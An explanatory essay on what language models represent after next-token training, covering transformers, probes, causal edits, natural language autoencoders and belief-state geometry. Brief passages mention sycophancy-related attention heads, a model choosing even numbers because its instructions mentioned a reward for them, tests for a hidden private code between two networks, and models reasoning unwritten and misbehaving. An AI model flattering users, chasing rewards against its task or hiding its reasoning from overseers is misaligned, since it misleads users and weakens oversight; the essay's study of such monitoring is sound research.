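# What language models represent after learning to predict text, and how their knowledge is spread across parameters

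## How a language model learns by predicting text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, which nobody writes by hand. It begins with a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers have found structure inside these networks that corresponds to grammar, places, emotions and facts, but they disagree about how much of that structure the task requires.

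*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the task of predicting text to Claude Shannon, who around 1950 had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter and corrected each wrong guess. In a simplified version of the game, the passage began "THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT". The player guessed THE correctly, missed R, O and O, and then guessed the M. Mistakes are more common at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. Training a language model works in much the same way, except that each correction changes the network.

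### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Modern language models predict tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm draws up the list of tokens beforehand from chunks that occur often in a body of text. Such lists typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. Common English words mostly get one token each. German words tend to be split into more tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German title of 12 words. The network receives only each token's number in the list, not its spelling, which is why models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

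Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with a four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. Question answering works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

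Training needs a measure of how good a prediction was. It uses only one number from the whole distribution, the probability p of the token that in fact came next, and the cost is −log₂ p bits. If the true token had probability 0.25, the cost is 2 bits, because 0.25 is ½ × ½ and each halving costs one bit. Certainty in the right token costs nothing. A true token with one chance in a thousand costs about 10 bits. The average over a text of T predictions is the loss:

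loss = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is called cross-entropy. Most software computes it with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, which shrinks every value by the same factor and changes nothing else. A model minimizes its average loss by giving each continuation exactly the probability with which it follows the preceding text. Even then the loss stays above zero, because nobody could predict every word of a novel.

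People are rather bad at predicting the next token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which a model 1% the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, beat humans at the task. Achieving a low loss is evidently different from understanding a text as a human reader does, though the two may overlap.

### One sentence through a transformer

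Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. After the words "The flowers in the vase", the next word may well be "are" and should hardly ever be "is", because the subject, "flowers", is plural. If each word is one token, "flowers" is three tokens before "vase", the nearest noun. "Vase" is singular, so a prediction based on it would wrongly favor "is".

The network first uses each token's number to look up a row in a large table. That row, called the token's embedding, is a vector, or list of numbers. It has 512 numbers in the original transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. In the simplest design, the network then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence. The five tokens are now five vectors, and the one for "vase" contains no information about the flowers.

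*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examines a transformer that goes straight from embedding to output, with no layers in between. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so after "vase" it would produce whatever usually follows that word.

Attention supplies what is missing. From the vector at each position the network computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three matrices. It then compares the query at "vase" with the key at every position up to and including "vase":

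score = (query · key) / √(length of the key vector)

Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies that average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "vase". If the query at "vase" closely matches the key at "flowers", the vector at this last position now contains information about "flowers", possibly including that the word is plural. Each layer runs several of these units, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer.

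Attention at each word uses only the text up to that word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a chicken that "didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. The adjective comes after "it", so the vector at "it" is the same in both cases, and in their illustration the attention weights there are high on both "chicken" and "road".

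After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. One matrix stretches the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), a simple function sets every negative number to zero, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to size:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Setting negative values to zero lets the layer respond to a combination of conditions in a way that no sum of separate responses could. According to Barolo, about two thirds of a model's constants are in these layers, which is one reason researchers have searched them for stored facts.

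Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the state h after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. In their account, attention heads are the only part of the transformer that moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another.

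Models have from a dozen layers to more than a hundred; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector at "vase" and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a well-trained model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is". The network does the same calculation at the other four positions, so in training even a short sentence provides a prediction to score after every word.

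### How training changes the network

The constants in all these matrices are the parameters, or weights. They start as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are useless. If the model spreads probability evenly over a list of 65,536 tokens, encoding each token takes 16 bits.

Gradient descent brings the loss down from there. After a batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the arithmetic and finds, for each parameter θ, how steeply the loss L would rise if that parameter went up a little. Every parameter then takes a small step the other way:

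θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here η sets the size of the step. If the model gave "are" a probability of only 0.05 after "The flowers in the vase", the update adjusts embeddings, attention matrices and feed-forward weights together so that "are" would get a slightly higher probability next time. The procedure includes no explicit rules of grammar. But later batches reinforce a change that also helps with thousands of other plural subjects, and they tend to undo one that helps here but hurts elsewhere. Training Llama 3.1 405B this way adjusted 405 billion parameters over more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers design the process but, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

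A language model uses the same parameters at every position in every text. The feed-forward weights that process "flowers" also process "vase", a recipe or a line of computer code. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, say 8 of 256, but all texts still share the same set of networks.

The vector at each position can hold more than what helps predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, an error at a later position sends a correction back through attention to the earlier positions that fed it, so training can build up information at "flowers" that becomes useful only at "are". In circuit sharing, a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at others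 where it is useless, because all positions use the same parameters.

The experimenters tested the idea on small transformers, using sequences whose first half was random tokens and whose second half repeated whichever tokens had been most frequent. Counting tokens doesn't help predict the random half, but ordinary models still encoded the most frequent token so far while processing it. This encoding was most fragile in models for which the experimenters had blocked both routes. A harder version of the task needs two layers of attention working together, and models could not learn it without pre-caching.

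### Parameters and activations

A language model can therefore hold information in two places, its parameters and its activations. The parameters are fixed once training ends and are the same for every input. The activations, which include the residual stream at every position, are numbers the network computes anew for each input. The fact that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* can come from the parameters alone. If a prompt mentions that Anna hid her spare key in the blue tin, that fact is only in the activations, and it is gone when the next conversation starts. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about worked examples in a prompt, which can improve a model's performance on a new task without changing any parameters.

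A model's parameters determine which activations a given text produces, so a fact stored in the parameters has to appear in the activations before it can affect an answer. Activations are more convenient for experimenters than parameters. Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that researchers can record, replace and restore every internal state of such a network, which no one can do with a brain.

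### Base models and what comes after

A base model is a network that has had only pretraining, which is training to predict the next token. It continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns.

Turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes post-training. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment compares two responses to the same instruction and trains the model towards the one that a person or another model chose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that deployed systems have almost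 always had some post-training.

Post-training used to be a small final step, but Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, now put its size at up to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much text as GPT-3's entire pretraining. One of their experiments gives reason to doubt that benchmark scores measure what a model learned from predicting text. They trained networks of the Qwen 2.5 design, starting from random parameters, on about 2.6 million worked answers to programming questions. A version with 14 billion parameters then scored 51% on a competitive programming benchmark, compared with 60% for the same network with its pretraining intact. Pretraining alone does little on tests of this sort. A small base model solved 2.4% of a set of mathematics problems before fine-tuning on worked solutions and 90.1% afterward.

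The experiment shows that a model can score high after training on a narrow set of text that closely resembles the test. It does not show that pretraining has no effect. The worked answers are also text, often generated by other language models, and the networks learned them by predicting tokens.

Other work suggests that pretraining contributes more. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning cannot supply missing basic skills unless it runs about as long as pretraining did, and reinforcement learning mostly sharpens lines of reasoning that the base model already has, though long runs can extend them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning greatly improves a model's first attempt, but that the base model often catches up if it gets enough tries. It suggests that there may be no single answer to whether such training creates new abilities,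 because so much depends on the state of the base model. Hassid and colleagues' result may conflict with this less than it seems to, since training on millions of long solutions is much like doing a fair amount of extra pretraining.

Post-training often builds on what the base model already contains. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer. These heads exist in the base model, and in the post-trained version the ten strongest had on average more than twice the effect. Laubrock compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, identified which statements were true almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly,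 and post-training fixed their answers. But post-training made answers worse on average when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes could distinguish the two kinds of text well.

An assistant's success may owe a lot to post-training, and a base model's wrong answer is weak evidence that the information is missing. The cleanest cases for studying text prediction are the activations and parameters of base models, and small networks that researchers train from scratch on fully known data. Researchers can ask three questions about these networks. The first is whether a model can reach a low loss without encoding the things the text describes. The second is what trained networks encode, which takes more to establish than finding a pattern in the activations. The third is whether networks store this information in a few identifiable parameters or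 spread it over many that also serve other purposes.

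## What it takes for a network to represent something

In machine learning, the word "representation" often means nothing more than a vector of activations. By that usage every network represents whatever it processes, and the claim that a language model represents plurals or places would be trivial. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. Drawing on accounts of representation in cognitive science, Harding proposes three conditions under which activations represent a property X of the input:

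1. Information: the activations carry information about X.
2. Use: the rest of the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about X.

Take "The flowers in the vase" again, and suppose the vector at "vase" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The vector then carries information about the subject. If later layers make "are" more likely than "is" because of this information, they use it. If a confusing sentence led the network to mark a singular subject as plural and therefore predict "are", the vector would misrepresent the subject. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it.

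Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would edit the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun, changing nothing else, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the original activations misrepresented the word. Activations with no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent the word in this way.

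Philosophers disagree about these conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the one about error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a narrow domain. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, doesn't insist that they are necessary and sufficient, and treats the evidence for them as a matter of degree. Either way, the conditions about information and use matter most, because experimenters usually test those.

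### Probes and random labels

A probe tests for information. Let H(X) be the uncertainty about X, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(X | h) the uncertainty that remains afterward. The information that h carries about X is the difference:

I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

A probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(X | h), so the activations carry at least H(X) minus that loss in information about X. If half of all subjects are plural, H(X) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences indicates that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is plural.

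Being able to predict a property from a network's activations with a probe is a low bar for saying that the network represents it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe might recognize the word "flowers" and learn from its own training labels that "flowers" is plural. Its success would then be little evidence of what the language model had worked out.

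Hewitt and Liang measured this danger on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates today's transformers. They trained probes to assign each word in a text one of 45 part-of-speech labels. In a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. If "cat" got the adverb label, every "cat" counted as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

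| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real parts of speech, but the large one does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

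Random labels are an imperfect control for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes memorization the best strategy. A control works best when it matches the shortcut a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position controls for this, and all 50 of the main probes still beat their shuffled controls.

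Another check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found signals that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, and even some causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A random network scrambles its input but may preserve much of the information in it, which a probe can then find.

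None of these controls tests for use. A model can contain information that its answers fail to reflect, as Laubrock's base models did.

### Changing the number of a subject

To test for use, experimenters change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. BERT is therefore not a next-token predictor, but it faces the same problem with verbs. In "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", it should prefer "is", despite the plural "teachers" nearby. The experiment went as follows:

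1. Run BERT on many sentences and save 4,000 vectors from the position of the subject, split evenly between singular and plural. Each vector has 768 numbers.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. Its weights give a direction b₁ in which they differ. Erase that direction from the vectors, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until there are eight directions.
3. In a new sentence, measure how far each vector h extends along each direction, λⱼ = h · bⱼ, and replace h with h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ.
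4. Let the remaining layers run on the edited vectors, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

The value of α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the edit erases whatever the eight directions encode. With α = 2, it flips the vector to its mirror image, so that a singular subject should look plural. Erasing the subject's number should reduce BERT's accuracy to chance, about 50%, while reversing it should make BERT wrong nearly every time.

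BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of sentences before the edit, and the wrong verb in 84.6% after Hao and Linzen edited every position at layer 8 with α = 5. The edit seems to have changed little else. When they applied it to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Edits along eight random directions, by contrast, multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by about 53.

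Harding's account requires this specific kind of damage. If an experimenter erases number, a 99% preference for "is" over "are" should fall to about 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, the edit would probably have disturbed tense. Hao and Linzen's edit also puts BERT into a state that encodes the wrong number for the subject, and BERT produces the matching wrong verb. A fuller test of misrepresentation would check whether correcting the encoded number fixes verbs that BERT gets wrong without any edit.

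Similar edits work on models that predict the next token. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, to find features that mark plural nouns. Removing these features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs. Removing features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats unmarked nouns as singular. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

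### How an intervention can mislead

An edit can fail even though the network uses the information, because the information is also available elsewhere. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. When Hao and Linzen edited only BERT's representation of the subject in such sentences, the edit had no effect. In sentences without the second cue, the same edit in the lower half of the network brought accuracy close to zero. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of sentence might have concluded that BERT does not use the subject. Hao and Linzen accept that their method cannot prove that a network does not use an encoding.

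The opposite mistake is to find an effect that plays no part in how the network normally works. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set its value by hand at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". But when they left the model alone, the feature's value depended on "woman", the noun inside the clause, and the model did not use the feature to match the verb to "dogs". They now also require that a feature take clearly different values in singular and plural sentences without intervention.

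One reason for such false positives is that edits can produce activations that no ordinary text would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point at distance r√2 from the center, outside the disc, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution.

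Divergence from natural activations is often harmless. If an edit adds a vector v and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the network continues as before. In the cases that Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the edit produces the expected output by activating a pathway that ordinary text never activates. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Hao and Linzen's main result is open to this objection, since α = 5 moves the vectors to the opposite side at four times their original distance. Weaker edits, including the plain mirror image, had smaller effects of the same kind, which makes a hidden pathway less likely. Grant and colleagues propose penalizing edits that stray from natural activations, which reduced the divergence in a model with 7 billion parameters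 without making the interventions less accurate.

### Translating activations into text

Probes and edits test properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes a method that doesn't require choosing properties beforehand. It involves training two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original vector.

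Untrained copies write nonsense, so the verbalizer and reconstructor both begin with supervised training on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each vector. They then train together. The reconstructor learns by regression to reduce the squared distance between its vector and the original, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that make this distance small. A further penalty helps keep the texts readable. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 after training together.

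Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. For three Claude models, the explanations became more informative during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% in one classification test. They also tested whether the two networks shared a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

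The experimenters also tested whether the model uses what it represents. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. With a strong enough edit, the poem usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd numbers than a random edit did, and it cannot have done so simply by promoting a word the edit contained.

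The explanations also contain many false statements, which remained about as common throughout training. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage does not mention. Statements were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the input text this way, not statements about the model's thinking.

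The training objective explains much of this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. The wrong chronicle may well help the reconstructor because it points to the right country and period. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but related statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though their results were very noisy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev, who developed that system, took this mostly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Lek, Xia and colleagues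 (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of false statements by modeling the whole range of activations that fit an explanation.

Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes applies here too. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so when it reads an activation, it may infer things that the model itself never uses. Its explanations are most useful as hypotheses to test by intervention.

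### The retreat from a complete description

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break a network into understandable components and describe how they work together to produce its behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from this aim over the past year. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable, though not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey also notes that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that they have misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what was happening inside them.

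In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change of direction by their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers remain more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata holds that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Claims about a single property do not depend on who is right. Hao and Linzen, for example, did not have to explain the rest of BERT to show that it uses the grammatical number of a subject.

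## Does accurate prediction require a model of what lies behind the text?

In March 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word well, a model would have to work out from the clues who did it. Sutskever concludes in the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that a network which predicts text more accurately understands it better, because it learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

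A month later, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Its author only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which one they will make up takes a detailed model of that person. Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text does not limit a model to human abilities, and also doubted that a model would predict text by thinking as people do. If the argument works, it is a reason to expect models to encode the causes of a text, but not to copy the thinking of the people who wrote it.

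Neither of them set the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. Text depends on latent states, which are facts about its source that the text does not state but that affect what comes next.
2. A model can reach the minimal loss only if it tells apart latent states that lead to different continuations.
3. Training brings models close enough to the minimal loss.
4. Telling latent states apart amounts to representing them.

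If all four hold, a trained model represents whatever shapes its training text, including a murderer's identity, a narrator's mood and the social norms a writer takes for granted.

### Facts that the text does not state

The claim that text depends on latent states is hard to deny. A hidden Markov model is a process that is always in one of a set of hidden states. At each step it produces a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that any set of token sequences could have come from such a process, if it may have infinitely many states.

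But infinitely many different hidden Markov models can produce text with exactly the same probabilities. The only states that prediction itself singles out are groups of pasts that lead to the same probabilities for whatever comes next. A perfect predictor of detective novels must therefore distinguish texts that point to the butler from texts that point to the gardener, but it may or may not do so in terms of motives and alibis.

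Some facts may never affect text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if no text could distinguish them, so a model could not learn the difference from any amount of text. Such facts may be rarer than one would expect. In Sutskever's example, networks trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about how things look slowly gets into what people write.

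### What it costs to merge two states

Suppose that a story has either a cheerful or a gloomy narrator, with equal probability, and that the next word is either "luckily" or "sadly". A cheerful narrator writes "luckily" with probability 0.9, and a gloomy one with probability 0.1. A model that can tell which narrator it is reading has an average cost of

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

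A model that merges the two narrators does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore raises the loss at this position by 0.531 bits. If the choice comes up once in 10,000 tokens, though, this adds only about 0.00005 bits per token to the overall loss. The increase is even smaller when one state is rare. If 99% of narrators are cheerful, the best single probability for "luckily" is 0.892, and merging adds only 0.025 bits each time the choice comes up.

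A distinction that barely affects the average loss can still come up often enough in training for a network to learn it. In the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a distinction that matters once in 10,000 tokens would come up 1.5 billion times. Whether the network learns it depends partly on what else it could use the same parameters for, since its capacity is limited.

Dalla Riva proves a general version of this calculation. Let W be the latent state, C the text so far and Y the next token. An encoding sorts the latent states into groups, and the predictor knows the text so far and the group x, but not which state within the group is the true one. The lowest loss it can reach is

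L = H(Y | C, W) + E[ Σₓ πₓ · JSₓ ]

The first term is the irreducible entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the predictor knew the state exactly. The second is the excess, averaged over contexts. Here πₓ is the probability that the true state belongs to group x, and JSₓ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence within that group:

JSₓ = Σ_w α_w Σ_y P_w(y) · log₂ [ P_w(y) / P̄ₓ(y) ]

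P_w(y) is the probability of token y in state w, P̄ₓ(y) is the group's average probability for that token, and α_w is the share of state w in the group. The divergence measures how far the states' predictions lie from their average. For the two narrators, the irreducible entropy is 0.469 bits and the excess is 0.531 bits, which add up to a merging model's loss of 1 bit.

The excess is zero exactly when all the states in each group give the same next-token probabilities in every context that occurs in training. A model with minimal loss therefore needs to keep only the distinctions that matter for predicting its training text. If two states differ only in ways that never affect that text, the model may merge them, even if other text would reveal the difference. Adding new kinds of text can make more distinctions necessary, but it never makes an old one unnecessary as long as some of the old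 text remains.

Dalla Riva checked the equation on cases small enough to compute every term, using languages as the latent states and translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* as the text. Widening the range of contexts raised the number of languages or groups of languages that a predictor had to distinguish from one to five. If training also favors simple encodings, the distinctions that save the fewest bits are lost first. Dalla Riva suspects that these include whether a proof is valid or a program is correct, since such facts often have little influence on any single next token.

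### How close training comes to the minimum

These results describe the best possible predictor, not the one gradient descent finds. Nobody can measure how far a language model is from the minimal loss. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains, the measured loss is the entropy of language plus the model's excess loss, and a body of text gives only their sum. Separating them would require asking people how else each passage could have continued.

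In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objected that knowing what would minimize a loss reveals very little about what a particular system will do. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that models trained on human text cannot learn abilities humans lack. The post does rebut that idea, but inferring representation from prediction requires further argument. He took it as obvious that GPT would not learn to factor large products, though doing so would lower its loss. The third premise can hold for a narrator's mood and fail for prime factors, so it has to be checked for each kind of latent state.

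Training can also miss a solution that the network could easily represent. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) studied a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan had devised about star-shaped graphs. In each graph, several separate paths lead out from one node. Each text lists the graph's connections, names a start and a goal, and then gives the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to find which path leads to the goal. After that, each node has only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list.

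Transformers trained on next-token prediction quickly learned to pick any path and follow it, so they reached the goal half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. They predicted nearly every token correctly and failed only on the one that required looking ahead. Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has perfected this shortcut, learning the correct first step is at least as hard as learning whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, a problem known to be very hard for gradient descent.

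### Belief states

Dalla Riva's equation assumes that the predictor receives the group of the latent state. A language model has to infer this group from the text. Even a predictor that knew exactly how the text was produced would often be unsure of the current state. The best it could do is keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

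Shai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a process that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown point assigns each state a probability of ⅓. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore expects a random bit next with probability ⅔ and a fixed 0 with probability ⅓. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the observer now knows which state the process is in.

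In general, if η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of producing token x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾ · 1)

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Belief states contain more than the next token's probabilities. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 following "01", but has a ¾ probability of being 1 following "10". A predictor that forgot which pair it had seen would predict the next token just as well, but it would predict the one after that less well unless it could look back at the text.

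For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token moves the point by its own fixed rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly, for every possible text, produces a fractal, an intricate pattern that resembles itself at smaller scales. The fractal's shape depends only on the process, so they could predict in advance that it would appear in the network.

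They trained a transformer on next-token prediction and recorded its residual stream, a vector a of 64 numbers, at every position of every input. They also calculated the correct belief b for each position. Then they fitted a linear regression:

b ≈ Wa + c

The regression found a plane in the residual stream where the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. Fitting the regression on 20% of the data and testing it on the rest produced the same pattern. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression map everything to the center of the triangle, so it wasn't simply reproducing the shape of the beliefs it was fitted to.

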